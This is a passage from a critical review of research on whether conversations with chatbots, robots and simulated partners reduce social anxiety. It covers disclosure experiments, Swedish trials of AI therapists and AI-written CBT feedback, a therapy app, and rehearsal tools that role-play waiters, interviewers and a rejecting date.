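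These results may differ from those of the Ellie experiment because participants had more to gain from talking to a human. Ellie's supposed operator was an onlooker who offered no more company than the software did. In the later experiments, participants who were told their partner was human could expect someone who might understand them or become a friend. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter replies to an AI as a sign of lower motivation rather than greater fear. Someone could feel less judged by a chatbot and still tell it less because they see less point in doing so.

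The topic probably matters too. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more on computerised questionnaires than on traditional ones, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated agent or a human interviewer. People might disclose more to a person overall but be more willing to tell a machine about the things they are ashamed of.

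A newer meta-analysis covers 146 studies that compared interactions with artificial agents to interactions with humans. It found that people saw agents as less competent, likeable and socially present than humans, but generally trusted both about equally and had similar experiences of the interaction. Results varied widely between studies, especially for people's impressions of their partner, so the average may be a poor guide to any one kind of conversation.

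### An imagined consultation

People in a medical setting have reasons both to hide things and to want a human. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. The script was the same for everyone and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group saw it as a phone chat with "MindGuideBot", another saw it as a phone chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third imagined having the conversation face to face.

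Participants then rated how disinhibited they felt and how willing they would be to disclose private information.

| Average rating | Chatbot | Doctor through a computer | Doctor face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | 4.44 | 4.52 | 4.76 |
| Willingness to disclose | 3.85 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Agreement that they had chatted with a machine (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.12 | 3.10 |

The differences in disinhibition were not statistically significant. People were clearly less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to a doctor in person (*d* = 0.59), but they were also less willing to disclose to a doctor online than in person. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not significant, and its confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.83 points) is compatible with either no difference or a sizeable preference for the doctor. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people disclose less to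 chatbots than to humans, but their data support this only when the human is there in person.

The last row of the table makes even the comparison with the online doctor doubtful. People who had supposedly been chatting with Dr. Doe mostly agreed that they had chatted with a machine. Perhaps they didn't believe they were talking to a doctor, or perhaps they thought a chat on a phone counted as "machine-based". If they didn't believe it, the experiment largely failed to vary whether people thought they were talking to a human or a machine.

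A sample item from the disinhibition scale asks whether people feel "less constrained" discussing their mental health with this chatbot or doctor, but doesn't specify a comparison. Someone rating the chatbot may have compared it with a doctor, while someone rating the doctor may have compared him with their family. The disinhibition and disclosure scales also correlate at 0.88, so they may be measuring much the same thing. That makes it hard to argue that chatbots reduce disclosure without affecting inhibition.

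Willingness to disclose doesn't measure how judged a person feels. Someone who hears voices might feel no shame in front of a chatbot and still prefer a doctor, because a doctor can offer treatment. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust, privacy worries and a lack of authenticity explain the result, but they measured none of these. No one in the experiment disclosed anything, either. Imagining a conversation is especially different from having one for socially anxious people, because they dread facing a real doctor.

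### Do socially anxious people benefit more?

Most of these experiments can't show how people with social anxiety respond to machine and human listeners. Neither Gratch and colleagues nor Alsaad and colleagues measured social anxiety as a trait. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, and Keung and So excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, which would have removed many of the people most likely to value a non-judgmental listener.

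Two experiments from before ChatGPT did measure participants' social anxiety. Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, asked 108 people to imagine they were meeting a possible flatmate. The partner asked each participant ten questions, including what they felt most guilty about. A third saw the partner on ordinary video, a third saw a video filtered to hide the face, and a third saw an animated character that nodded at suitable moments. Two coders scored how much intimate information each participant revealed.

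Among those who saw the animated character, shyer people disclosed more (a standardised coefficient of 0.48). Neither video group showed a significant link. However, each group had only 36 people, and Kang and Gratch analysed the groups separately instead of testing whether the links differed. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can easily arise by chance. Everyone also believed that a person controlled the character, so if the effect is real, it came from not seeing a human face, which is also hidden when texting a friend.

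The other is a Japanese experiment that Laban and colleagues cite alongside their own contrary finding. Nineteen students each spoke about themselves for five minutes to a human playing a counsellor and five minutes to Robovie, a 120 cm tall robot. Both listeners nodded, made small sounds of acknowledgement and asked students who fell silent to say more. The students believed the robot worked by itself, but a person was operating it. The students rated their anxiety at rest, after learning whom they would meet, and after the conversation.

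The more socially anxious students felt less anxious when they were expecting to talk to the robot than when they were expecting to talk to the human. After the conversations, students reported less tension if they had talked to the robot, but this was about equally true of the more and less anxious ones. The extra benefit for anxious students therefore came before the conversation, which matters in practice because dread makes people cancel appointments.

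But the more anxious group had only seven students. The human counsellor was also always of the opposite sex to the student, which may have made that meeting more daunting than usual. A robot might have had less of an advantage over a counsellor of the same sex.

*AI conversation partners exceed expectations and elicit less anticipatory anxiety* reports a similar experiment with language models. Participants felt less anxious before talking with AI agents than before talking with real people, and the AI conversations went better than they had predicted. The same software turned speech into text and back in both conversations, so a friendlier face or voice can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence than the robot study provides that merely expecting a human listener makes people more nervous.

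### Bodily stress

People may say they feel calm with a chatbot because they think they should, and physical measurements are one way to check. In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to a conversation with a human, a conversation with a language model or a control condition. They recorded heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats, which tend to shrink under stress. Talking to a human was the physically stressful option, but it also reduced loneliness. This finding comes from a conference poster. If it holds up, some of the stress people avoid by talking to a chatbot may be part of what makes company worthwhile.

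The Austrian waiting-room study in *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* bears on whether a machine can calm someone who is already under stress. A real companion did better than a computer agent in that study, which also had a group supported by an avatar, a virtual figure that stands for a real person. Heart rates after the stress task did not differ detectably between the avatar and agent groups, though with groups this small, only a large difference would have shown up. After a short recovery, the groups no longer differed.

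A fair test of whether a chatbot calms socially anxious people would have to include an audience that evaluates them. *Context-Dependent Autonomic Responses in Social Anxiety During Cognitive-Emotional Stress* (2025) reports that socially anxious people reacted physically much like everyone else to a demanding and emotional task when nobody was evaluating them. A chatbot that calms people during difficult puzzles may therefore do nothing for the reaction to being evaluated that distinguishes social anxiety.

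*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes recording people over repeated sessions, either with their own artificial partner, with a matched alternative, or alone. Comparing the two partners would show whether any calming effect comes from that particular partner or from having something to talk to. Adding a human listener and a speech in front of strangers would make this a direct test of whether such partners buffer stress in people with social anxiety.

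### What one session can show

Because these experiments assign people at random, they can show that a belief about the listener changes how judged people feel, how much they reveal or how nervous they are before the conversation. Almost all of them stopped measuring within minutes of the conversation, so they can't show that anyone is less afraid of other people the following week.

How people respond to a machine in a first session may not predict how they respond later. In *Experiences of a Motivational Interview Delivered by a Robot* (Galvão Gomes da Silva, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2018), many of the 20 participants liked how non-judgmental the robot was, but most had felt tense until they got used to it. The caregivers in Laban and colleagues' study disclosed more and more to a robot over ten conversations in five weeks. But Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who talked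 repeatedly to a virtual human became more concerned with looking good, while those who used a text system became less concerned. People may come to care what a lifelike partner thinks of them.

Feeling better after each conversation does not necessarily lead to lasting improvement. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which students felt less negative immediately after texting a chatbot. After two weeks, they were as lonely as students who had written one sentence a day in a journal.

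## Clinical trials with socially anxious adults

To find out whether talking to a language model makes people less afraid of others, researchers have to follow participants for weeks and measure their social anxiety. Two large trials of therapy chatbots measured other outcomes. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry about many things) or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants' symptoms improved significantly, and they trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional.

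The other trial appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waitlist. After twelve weeks, general anxiety had fallen about 2.2 points more on a 21-point scale with Kai than in either of the other groups. The other main outcomes were depression, post-traumatic stress, well-being and life satisfaction. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, notes that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai and that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy.

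Neither of these studies was about social anxiety, and a student could worry less about exams and money but still dread speaking in a seminar. Researchers at Stockholm University have since run two trials with adults who were socially anxious enough to qualify for treatment.

### Two AI therapists and a waitlist

For *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson and colleagues recruited 102 Swedish adults in April 2025, mostly through social media. They randomly assigned 34 each to AI-delivered CBT, AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy and a waitlist. Treatment lasted four weeks, and participants could message their assistant at any time, up to a daily limit.

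In Stockholm University's Anna vs. Judith project, the CBT assistant explained how anxiety works, helped participants question their fearful thoughts, and encouraged exposure and behavioural experiments. The psychodynamic assistant was based on the idea that feelings a person isn't fully aware of trigger anxiety, and that the person defends against these feelings in ways that make social anxiety worse, such as attributing them to other people. It encouraged participants to notice such feelings and the patterns they repeated in relationships. Participants knew the assistants as Samuel and Simon, and the researchers didn't tell them which therapy they were getting.

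After four weeks, SPIN scores had fallen by 9.6 points in the psychodynamic group, 8.8 in the CBT group and 6.6 on the waitlist. The psychodynamic group ended 5.3 points below the waitlist (95% confidence interval −12.7 to 2.2, *d* = 0.43) and the CBT group 2.2 points below it (−9.5 to 5.2, *d* = 0.18). Neither difference was statistically significant. About 41% of the psychodynamic group, 38% of the CBT group and 35% of the waitlist had improved by at least 30%.

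These intervals are wide because the researchers recruited only enough people to detect moderate-to-large effects, and about a third of those in treatment didn't complete the final questionnaire. The results are therefore consistent with either a worthwhile benefit at four weeks or none.

People on waitlists for social anxiety treatment usually change little, and regression to the mean probably explains only part of the drop in symptoms on this waitlist. Hlynsson and colleagues speculate that weekly questions about avoidance led participants to start facing what they feared, and that looking forward to a new AI treatment also helped.

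### One month later

A month after treatment ended, the psychodynamic group scored 7.9 points lower than the waitlist group, a statistically significant difference (*d* = 0.65). The CBT group scored 6.2 points lower than the waitlist group, but this difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.51). These results don't establish that only psychodynamic therapy works, or that it takes longer to show its effect.

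The starting scores suggest otherwise. These comparisons use each group's score at follow-up, and the psychodynamic group had happened to start 2.26 points below the waitlist. The CBT group had started almost level with it. Subtracting the head start gives

psychodynamic: 7.87 − 2.26 = 5.61 points

CBT: 6.22 − 0.03 = 6.19 points.

The same subtraction also reduces the psychodynamic group's effect at the end of treatment from 0.43 to about 0.25. Subtracting the whole chance difference probably overcorrects a little, since some of it would have faded anyway. Still, the two therapy groups had improved by about the same amount relative to the waitlist, though only one group's improvement was statistically significant. When Hlynsson and colleagues compared the two therapies directly, they found no significant difference at either time.

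A gain of about six points is still half a standard deviation, and it may well be real. But in describing their methods, the researchers limit comparisons with the waitlist to the end of treatment, while their hypotheses also mention the follow-up. They hadn't published an analysis plan showing which they intended. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2026), they submitted the entry three weeks after enrolling the first participant, and it became public the following April.

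According to the same entry, people on the waitlist could start treatment after four weeks. If some did, their improvement would have narrowed the gap at one month, so early treatment can't explain why the gap widened.

Even if treated participants had clearly improved more than the waitlist group, the trial would not have shown that the conversations helped. Treated participants got both the conversations and a therapy's ideas and exercises, and no group got that material alone. The researchers also can't say whether people who talked more improved more. The app encrypted messages on participants' phones to protect privacy, so nobody knows how many each person sent.

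Participants valued the assistant's instant availability and lack of judgment, which they said made it easier to seek support when they were acutely anxious. Some were frustrated when it forgot what they had told it or repeated exercises. One found the constant responses overwhelming and asked for limits on daily and weekly use because, in the researchers' paraphrase, "the app just keeps responding no matter what". Zaboski and colleagues also worry about this lack of friction.

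### A programme with letters from an AI

The second trial used a language model for a narrower task. In online CBT, patients work through written modules, and a therapist spends about 20 minutes per patient each week commenting on their homework. Hlynsson and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could write those comments, and whether it matters who patients think wrote them. They randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups.

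| Who wrote the feedback | What researchers told participants | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 |
| Human | Human | 45 |
| AI | Human | 44 |
| Human | AI | 43 |
| Nobody (self-help) | No feedback | 44 |
| Nobody (waitlist) | Treatment later | 43 |

The first five groups had the same nine-week programme, in which they learned about social anxiety, tested their fearful predictions and faced situations they feared. Participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. Afterwards the researchers offered to tell participants who had really written the feedback, and only about a fifth of them wanted to know.

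Participants received feedback about once a week. According to the trial's ISRCTN entry, each message was 200 to 350 words long, and the AI system could use the programme manual, the participant's weekly SPIN scores, and their earlier homework and messages. The researchers used OpenAI models and instructed them to match the style of human therapists. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them.

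Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, ten of them psychology students in their final semester. They knew about the deception but not what any particular participant had heard.

The trial was very different from chatting with an assistant at any hour. Participants had a structured programme and one letter a week, and a psychologist checked the model's messages before they were sent. The psychologist approved every message, which is encouraging, but the trial can't show how a model would do unsupervised.

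The treatment worked well. After nine weeks, the five treated groups together scored 13.6 SPIN points lower than the waitlist (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 18.0, *d* = 1.23). The waitlist started about 2.6 points higher, but subtracting that whole difference still leaves an effect of about one standard deviation.

### Whether AI feedback was as good

A small enough trial of almost any two treatments will find no significant difference between them, so researchers who want to show that a cheaper treatment is about as good as the usual one need a stricter test.

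In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable. Hlynsson and colleagues set this limit, called the margin, at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 SPIN points.

The researchers then estimated the difference between AI and human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the AI is acceptable even in the worst plausible case, and they can call it non-inferior.

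People who received AI feedback ended up an estimated 1.15 points more anxious than those who received human feedback. The standard error, which measures how uncertain that estimate is, was 2.41, so the interval was

1.15 ± 1.97 × 2.41, or about −3.6 to 5.9.

AI feedback could therefore be anywhere from 3.6 points better than a therapist's to 5.9 points worse. Since 5.9 is above the non-inferiority margin of 3.32, the trial did not establish non-inferiority. It also didn't show that AI feedback was worse, because the interval includes zero.

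In a Bayesian analysis, the researchers also estimated a 79% probability that the difference was within the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that the AI was worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than the margin. A health service with long queues might reasonably accept those odds.

The estimate of 1.15 points, however, depends on how the analysis handles missing data. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, the average score was 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. Part of this four-point gap was there at the start, and adjusting for starting scores reduced it to 3.12 points. The main analysis also included the weekly scores of people who later stopped responding, which reduced it further to 1.15. The researchers prefer this smaller estimate because people who finish may not be typical. That is reasonable, but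 only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback finished, so the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that earlier scores are a fair guide to how the others would have ended up.

Stockholm University's press release *AI or human?* (2026) gives a final score of about 26 with human feedback, which makes the gap look like two points. The score in the paper is 24.2. The paper's average for all four feedback groups is 26.2, so that figure may have been used in the release by mistake.

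The trial also stopped early. The researchers had planned for 480 participants, 320 of them with feedback, but enrolled 263 and 176. They don't explain why. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with the same spread and dropout, the full sample would have given

2.41 × √(176 / 320) ≈ 1.79,

and an interval of about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. That is still wider than the margin. Even if AI and human feedback had come out exactly equal, the full trial would narrowly have failed to establish non-inferiority. A trial that settles the question will probably need fewer people to drop out as well as more to join. Stockholm University says the researchers are planning a larger one.

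The trial's ISRCTN entry is dated 9 April 2026, in the last month of recruitment, which began in August 2025. The researchers say they set the margin in advance, and an ethics authority approved the study in March 2025, but there is no public plan from before the trial that outsiders can check the margin against. Per Carlbring, who led the trial, has received fees from OpenAI within the past three years. He and another researcher on the trial edit the journal that published both trials, though a different editor handled this paper.

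### Feedback compared with no feedback

Two kinds of feedback would produce equal results if neither had any effect, so equal results alone don't show that either works. A trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one is called its assay sensitivity. Here, comparison with the self-help group tests whether feedback helps, because that group had the same nine modules but received no comments on its homework.

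The people who received feedback did not do detectably better than the self-help group. Their final scores were an estimated 0.96 points higher, which is worse (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 6.60, *d* = 0.09). According to the ISRCTN entry, the researchers had expected feedback to give an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5.1 points. The interval just excludes a benefit that large.

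A benefit of two or three points from feedback remains quite possible after this trial. Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group completed the final questionnaire, and those who persist with a programme on their own may be unusually motivated. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which online treatment was slightly more effective with human guidance than with technological guidance.

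But the large improvement over the waitlist must come mainly from the programme, which all the treated groups had, because only some of them also received written feedback. A language model wrote the feedback for half of the people who got it, and the trial didn't detect any benefit from feedback by either the model or a therapist. The trial is therefore good evidence for online CBT but weak evidence for AI as a conversation partner. A headline such as "AI therapy works as well as a therapist for social anxiety" would credit the model with an effect that people also got from the modules alone.

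The result fits the view that fear of other people fades when someone faces them and finds out what happens, as the programme had participants do. The trial doesn't prove this view, because every treated group did the exposure exercises, so it can't separate their effect from that of the reading or the attention training.

To measure the effect of the conversation partner, researchers could give everyone the same programme and add an AI assistant for a random half. A third group with an equally engaging assistant that talked about unrelated topics would show whether any extra benefit came from the assistant's advice or just from talking to it.

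### What participants expected

Before assigning anyone to a group, Hlynsson and colleagues had 349 people rate how credible the treatment seemed, once imagining that a human would write the feedback and once imagining that an AI would. The human version averaged 35.0 and the AI version 30.0, and 74% of people found the human version more credible. Among those who took part, about half would have chosen a human, 13% would have chosen an AI, and most of the rest had no preference. The recruitment material mentioned AI, so people who strongly disliked the idea may never have applied.

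Low expectations can make a treatment less effective. In a trial of the antidepressant escitalopram for social anxiety disorder, researchers described the drug correctly to some participants and told others it was a placebo with side effects. Fewer than a third as many people responded to the drug in the second group as in the first.

Nothing similar happened with feedback. People who thought their feedback came from an AI did no worse than the others, and their scores were an estimated 0.7 points better (95% confidence interval −5.5 to 4.1, where negative values are in their favour). Therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks, also didn't depend detectably on what the researchers had told them.

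The deception only partly worked, though. At the end of treatment, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those given human feedback labelled as human averaged 58. Those given AI feedback labelled as human averaged 35, so many of them suspected the truth. The average was 30 for human feedback labelled as AI and 22 for AI feedback labelled as AI.

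The trial therefore mostly compared people who were fairly sure they had an AI with people who were less sure. That is a much weaker contrast than in the Ellie experiment, where the researchers kept only participants who believed what they were told. The Stockholm researchers also didn't measure whether participants felt judged, so AI feedback might have been less embarrassing to receive and still have had no effect on symptoms.

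### A bond with the helper

Both trials measured the alliance with a six-item questionnaire that has a maximum score of 30. In *Anna vs. Judith*, the average score rose from about 22 for both assistants in the first week to 25.1 for the psychodynamic assistant and 24.2 for the CBT assistant in the fourth. These are high scores for a relationship with a program, though people who disliked their assistant were presumably more likely to stop filling in the questionnaire.

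In the feedback trial, therapeutic alliance grew over the nine weeks whether an AI or a human wrote the feedback. According to Stockholm University, some participants who received AI feedback replied that nobody had ever understood them so well and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

Feeling understood matters for treatment if it helps people become less anxious. Hlynsson and colleagues looked for this by dividing the treatment into three phases and testing whether alliance in one phase predicted symptoms in the next, after taking earlier symptoms into account. It did, but weakly. Each extra point of alliance went with a SPIN score 0.11 points lower in the next phase. Someone who rated the alliance five points higher than another participant with the same symptoms would be

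5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6 points

less anxious a few weeks later, on a 68-point scale.

The researchers read this as tentative support for the view that a stronger alliance causes improvement, because symptoms did not significantly predict later alliance. But both links were tiny (standardised coefficients of −0.07 and 0.04), and the researchers don't report testing whether one was stronger than the other. They acknowledge that the result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. It also comes from comparing 86 people with each other, so it could arise because conscientious participants both warm to their therapist and do more of the exercises. In *Anna vs. Judith*, people with a stronger alliance in the final week tended to have lower scores afterwards, but the link was not statistically significant.

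People can form something like a therapeutic bond with a language model and may be moved by what it writes, but neither trial gives much reason to think that the bond itself makes them less afraid of other people.

### An app with nobody to talk to

Studies of automated treatment without conversation offer another way to judge what conversation adds. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* (Garvert, McFadyen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Alena, a smartphone app based on Clark and Wells's 1995 model of social anxiety. Users listen to short audio lessons and fill in worksheets on each part of the model, from negative beliefs to post-mortems of social events. The app also helps them plan real-life exposure. No therapist is involved, and the recommended content takes 10 to 20 minutes a week. The researchers worked for the company that makes the app.

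Researchers ran two trials with people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone scored at least 30 on the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), but nobody had a diagnostic interview. The first trial had 102 women aged 18 to 35 and lasted four weeks. The second had 248 men and women aged 18 to 75, lasted eight weeks, and added a moderated online forum and mindfulness exercises. The researchers paid people for answering surveys but not for using the app, and half of the users still completed at least 85% of the programme.

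In both trials, people with the app improved significantly more than those on the waitlist. The table sets the results beside those from Stockholm.

| Treatment | Weeks | Fall in SPIN score, treated | Fall in SPIN score, waitlist | Reported *d* against waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychodynamic therapy | 4 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 0.43 |
| AI CBT | 4 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 0.18 |
| Online CBT, with or without feedback | 9 | about 14 | about 3 | 1.23 |
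| Alena, first trial | 4 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Alena, second trial | 8 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 0.42 |

People using Alena improved almost as much in eight weeks as people in the Stockholm programme did in nine, although the Stockholm programme's effect size was three times as large. Most of that gap comes from the waitlists, since people on Alena's improved by more than seven points and people on Stockholm's by about three. In calculating *d*, Garvert and colleagues also divided by the spread of the changes in score, which was wider than the spread of starting scores that the Stockholm researchers used.

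It is unclear why the waitlist groups differ so much. Regression to the mean alone would produce a fall of roughly three points. Weekly questionnaires might explain the larger falls, but the Stockholm feedback trial scheduled them too. An effect size measured against a waitlist depends a good deal on how much the waitlist group's scores change.

Comparing a chatbot with another activity is a harder test than comparing it with a waitlist. The meta-analysis *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found an effect on general anxiety of 0.28 against passive controls such as waitlists and 0.18 against active ones, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Neither Stockholm trial compared an AI therapist with another activity that took participants as much time.

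With those cautions in mind, Alena's users improved by 5.4 to 5.7 points more than their waitlists by the end of treatment, and users of the two AI therapists improved by 2.1 to 3.0 points more than theirs. Alena's results show that an automated treatment can lower social anxiety without a conversation partner. The comparison doesn't show that worksheets work better than conversation, because the trials recruited different people in different countries. In the second Alena trial, the difference from the waitlist had grown slightly four weeks after the researchers withdrew the app. By then, 63% of the app's users had improved by at least ten points, compared with 36% of the waitlist.

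None of these trials counted how often participants spoke to people, went to parties or answered the phone. The Alena trials came closest, with a questionnaire on how much participants' difficulties interfered with work, home life, and social and leisure activities. In the second trial, scores on this 40-point questionnaire improved by 4.3 points with the app and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.16). In an exploratory analysis of the weekly scores, however, the app group improved faster.

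## Rehearsal with simulated partners and speaking up in class

The AI therapists in *Anna vs. Judith* talked with participants about their fears. A language model can also play the person someone is afraid of, such as a waiter, an interviewer or a date. Someone who dreads ordering in a café can practice at home every evening. If the practice works, ordering from a human waiter should get easier too, but few researchers have tested whether it does.

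### Six days of simulated exposure

In *VChatter*, GPT-4 plays both a therapist who plans the practice and the people the user practises with, who appear as animated characters and speak aloud.

On the first day, the therapist character asks about the user's anxiety and tries to find its source. For example, it asks a student who is afraid of talking to teachers whether the problem is the teacher's authority or being called to the office. The program draws up a six-day plan with a scene and a task for each day. An easy task might be to order food from a café server of the opposite sex. One of the hardest was to play truth or dare with two characters at once. Users do two easy scenes of about 10 minutes each, two medium ones of about 20 and two hard ones of about 30, for a total of about two hours. They can rewrite a scene that looks too hard, for instance by replacing the server with a classmate.

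After each scene, the user reports to the therapist character, which gives advice and adjusts the plan. The program doesn't give this character the transcript, because the model's memory is limited, so the advice depends on the user's account. That is a weakness, because socially anxious people tend to judge a conversation by how anxious they felt. A transcript could correct this, as the video does in Clark and Wells's treatment, for instance by showing that the waiter understood the order the first time.

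Ten university students, all with LSAS scores of at least 60, used the system for six days. They improved on every measure.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety (a scale for adolescents) | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Loneliness | 48.1 | 45.8 |
| Avoidance of social activities (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Fear of social activities (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Sense of isolation (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 2.8 |

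(The paper's text swaps the figures for fear and isolation, but both fell.)

These changes were statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group. Social anxiety fell by 5.7 points, and the standard deviation at the start was 10.75, so

*d* = 5.7 / 10.75 ≈ 0.53.

The waitlist group in *Anna vs. Judith* improved by about as much without treatment, though over four weeks rather than six days. The study therefore can't show that the simulated conversations helped.

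It also does not establish whether real conversations became easier, and the only hints come from participants' comments. One man practised asking a waiter for recommendations and thought he would do the same in restaurants. A woman found it useful to imagine that strangers were robots, as the therapist character had suggested. This may well have calmed her, but it looks like a safety behaviour because it relies on pretending that nobody there can judge her.

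Eight of the ten participants preferred practising with the characters to practising with people. They liked having time to think, and one felt that a virtual person "wouldn't form a negative impression of me". Before building the system, the researchers had surveyed 36 students, who most often wanted a virtual partner to be outgoing and gentle. They therefore told the model to use gentle words even when playing someone irritable. One participant thought this made the hardest scenes unrealistic, but others appreciated it.

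The survey also suggests that some of the more anxious students might not use such a system. Students with LSAS scores between 30 and 60 rated the likely helpfulness of a virtual conversation partner at 6.3 out of 7, but those with higher scores rated it at only 4.7. Six of the more anxious students said they refused all social interaction and had almost no interest in a virtual partner, perhaps because even a gentle character seemed too much like a person.

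### Scripts for imagined scenes

People can also rehearse an encounter without a partner. In imaginal exposure, a CBT technique, the patient writes a detailed script of a feared scene and listens to a recording of it every day until it becomes less frightening. Many people find these scripts hard to write. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ImaginalExpoBot, a chatbot that writes them.

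The user picks one of eight scenes, such as a party, a job interview or meeting a new roommate. The chatbot asks whether the user has been through anything similar, what the place looks, sounds and smells like, how other people are behaving, and what the user feels and thinks. After 10 to 15 exchanges, the chatbot turns the answers into a second-person script ("You step into the lively party at your friend's house"), and a synthetic voice reads it aloud.

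The chatbot has no set levels, so the difficulty depends mostly on what the user enters. It is meant to keep people within a "window of tolerance", where they are uncomfortable enough to engage with the scene but not overwhelmed. Five therapists helped design it and recommended building scripts from ordinary details rather than catastrophes.

The same five therapists then tried the tool, and 19 people aged 18 to 23 used it for two weeks. The therapists found the scripts vivid, and one expected them to cause a small spike in anxiety that would stay within a useful range. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tool keeps anxiety in the window of tolerance, but they relied on opinions and comments and didn't measure anxiety during the exercises.

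They also don't report anxiety scores from before and after the two weeks. For safety, they excluded anyone with severe symptoms. The remaining participants had an average SPIN score of 20.3, close to the lowest cutoffs for probable social anxiety disorder, so many of them had little social anxiety to reduce.

Two participants connected the exercises to real events. One said practising had helped them avoid catastrophising about meeting a new roommate. The other said it had helped with an interview because "I knew what to do beforehand". That is sensible interview preparation, but exposure is supposed to make people less afraid when they don't know what will happen. A third participant complained that the chatbot "just regurgitated what I said to it".

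### A date that ends in rejection

David Lafortune and colleagues in Montreal built a simulated character that turns people down, and tested it with 32 heterosexual men who had been single for at least a year and were distressed about it. Petrova (2026) describes the study, published in the *Archives of Sexual Behavior*, in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*.

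The men browsed computer-generated profiles on a mock dating site, then exchanged text messages with a character called Marie. They spent 15 minutes on small talk and another 15 talking about their values, emotions and past relationships. In the last 15 minutes, the program made it clear that Marie wasn't interested. A psychotherapist sat in the room throughout and talked with each man between stages about any negative thoughts.

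Many of the men had feared that Marie would ignore, judge or abruptly abandon them. They generally felt more accepted, attractive and confident during the first two stages and worse during the rejection, but the therapist never had to step in to manage panic or severe sadness. Over the next three months, they reported less anxiety, loneliness and sexual distress. Their hostility and tendency to blame women for their romantic failures didn't change.

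This study had no control group either. The improvement could be due to regression to the mean or to the part of the session the men spent with a sympathetic psychotherapist. The researchers plan to test whether the practice improves the men's dealings with real people.

### What a difficult partner can teach

Marie's rejection gives a man no information about how women will respond to him, because the program rejected everyone. It could still make him less afraid. How much someone dreads an encounter depends on how likely a bad reaction seems and how bad it would be. As a rough model,

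dread = chance of a bad reaction × how bad it would be.

As an illustration, suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that a woman will turn him down, and rates how awful that would be at 9 out of 10. If his dread is the product of the two, it is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Practice with a character that is always kind changes neither number. But if a simulated partner such as Marie rejects him, and he feels hurt for a few minutes and then carries on, he might lower the 9 to a 5. His dread would then fall to 3.0, even though he would still expect rejection 60% of the time, an estimate he can only test by asking women out.

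A user also learns more from a warm response if the character is sometimes curt. But none of this works unless a machine's disapproval hurts a little. The men's drop in mood suggests that it can, as does Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which students felt more watched when a robot interviewer was critical.

A harsh partner could also do harm. Someone who freezes when a simulated interviewer is rude may conclude that they were right to be afraid. *VChatter* ruled out flooding, which confronts people with their worst fears at the start, as too aggressive. The men in Montreal could talk to a therapist minutes after Marie turned them down, whereas someone practising alone at home could not. None of these studies compared a kind character with a harsh one and then observed how people coped with a human, so the case for difficult partners rests mainly on theory.

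### Practice that carried over

The clearest evidence that practice with a model can change how people treat each other comes from Rehearsal, a system that Shaikh and colleagues built to help adults handle conflict through role-play and immediate feedback. *Lilo* (2026), a paper about a practice tool for children, summarises a randomised study in which people who had used Rehearsal behaved more cooperatively in an actual conflict than a control group given teaching materials instead.

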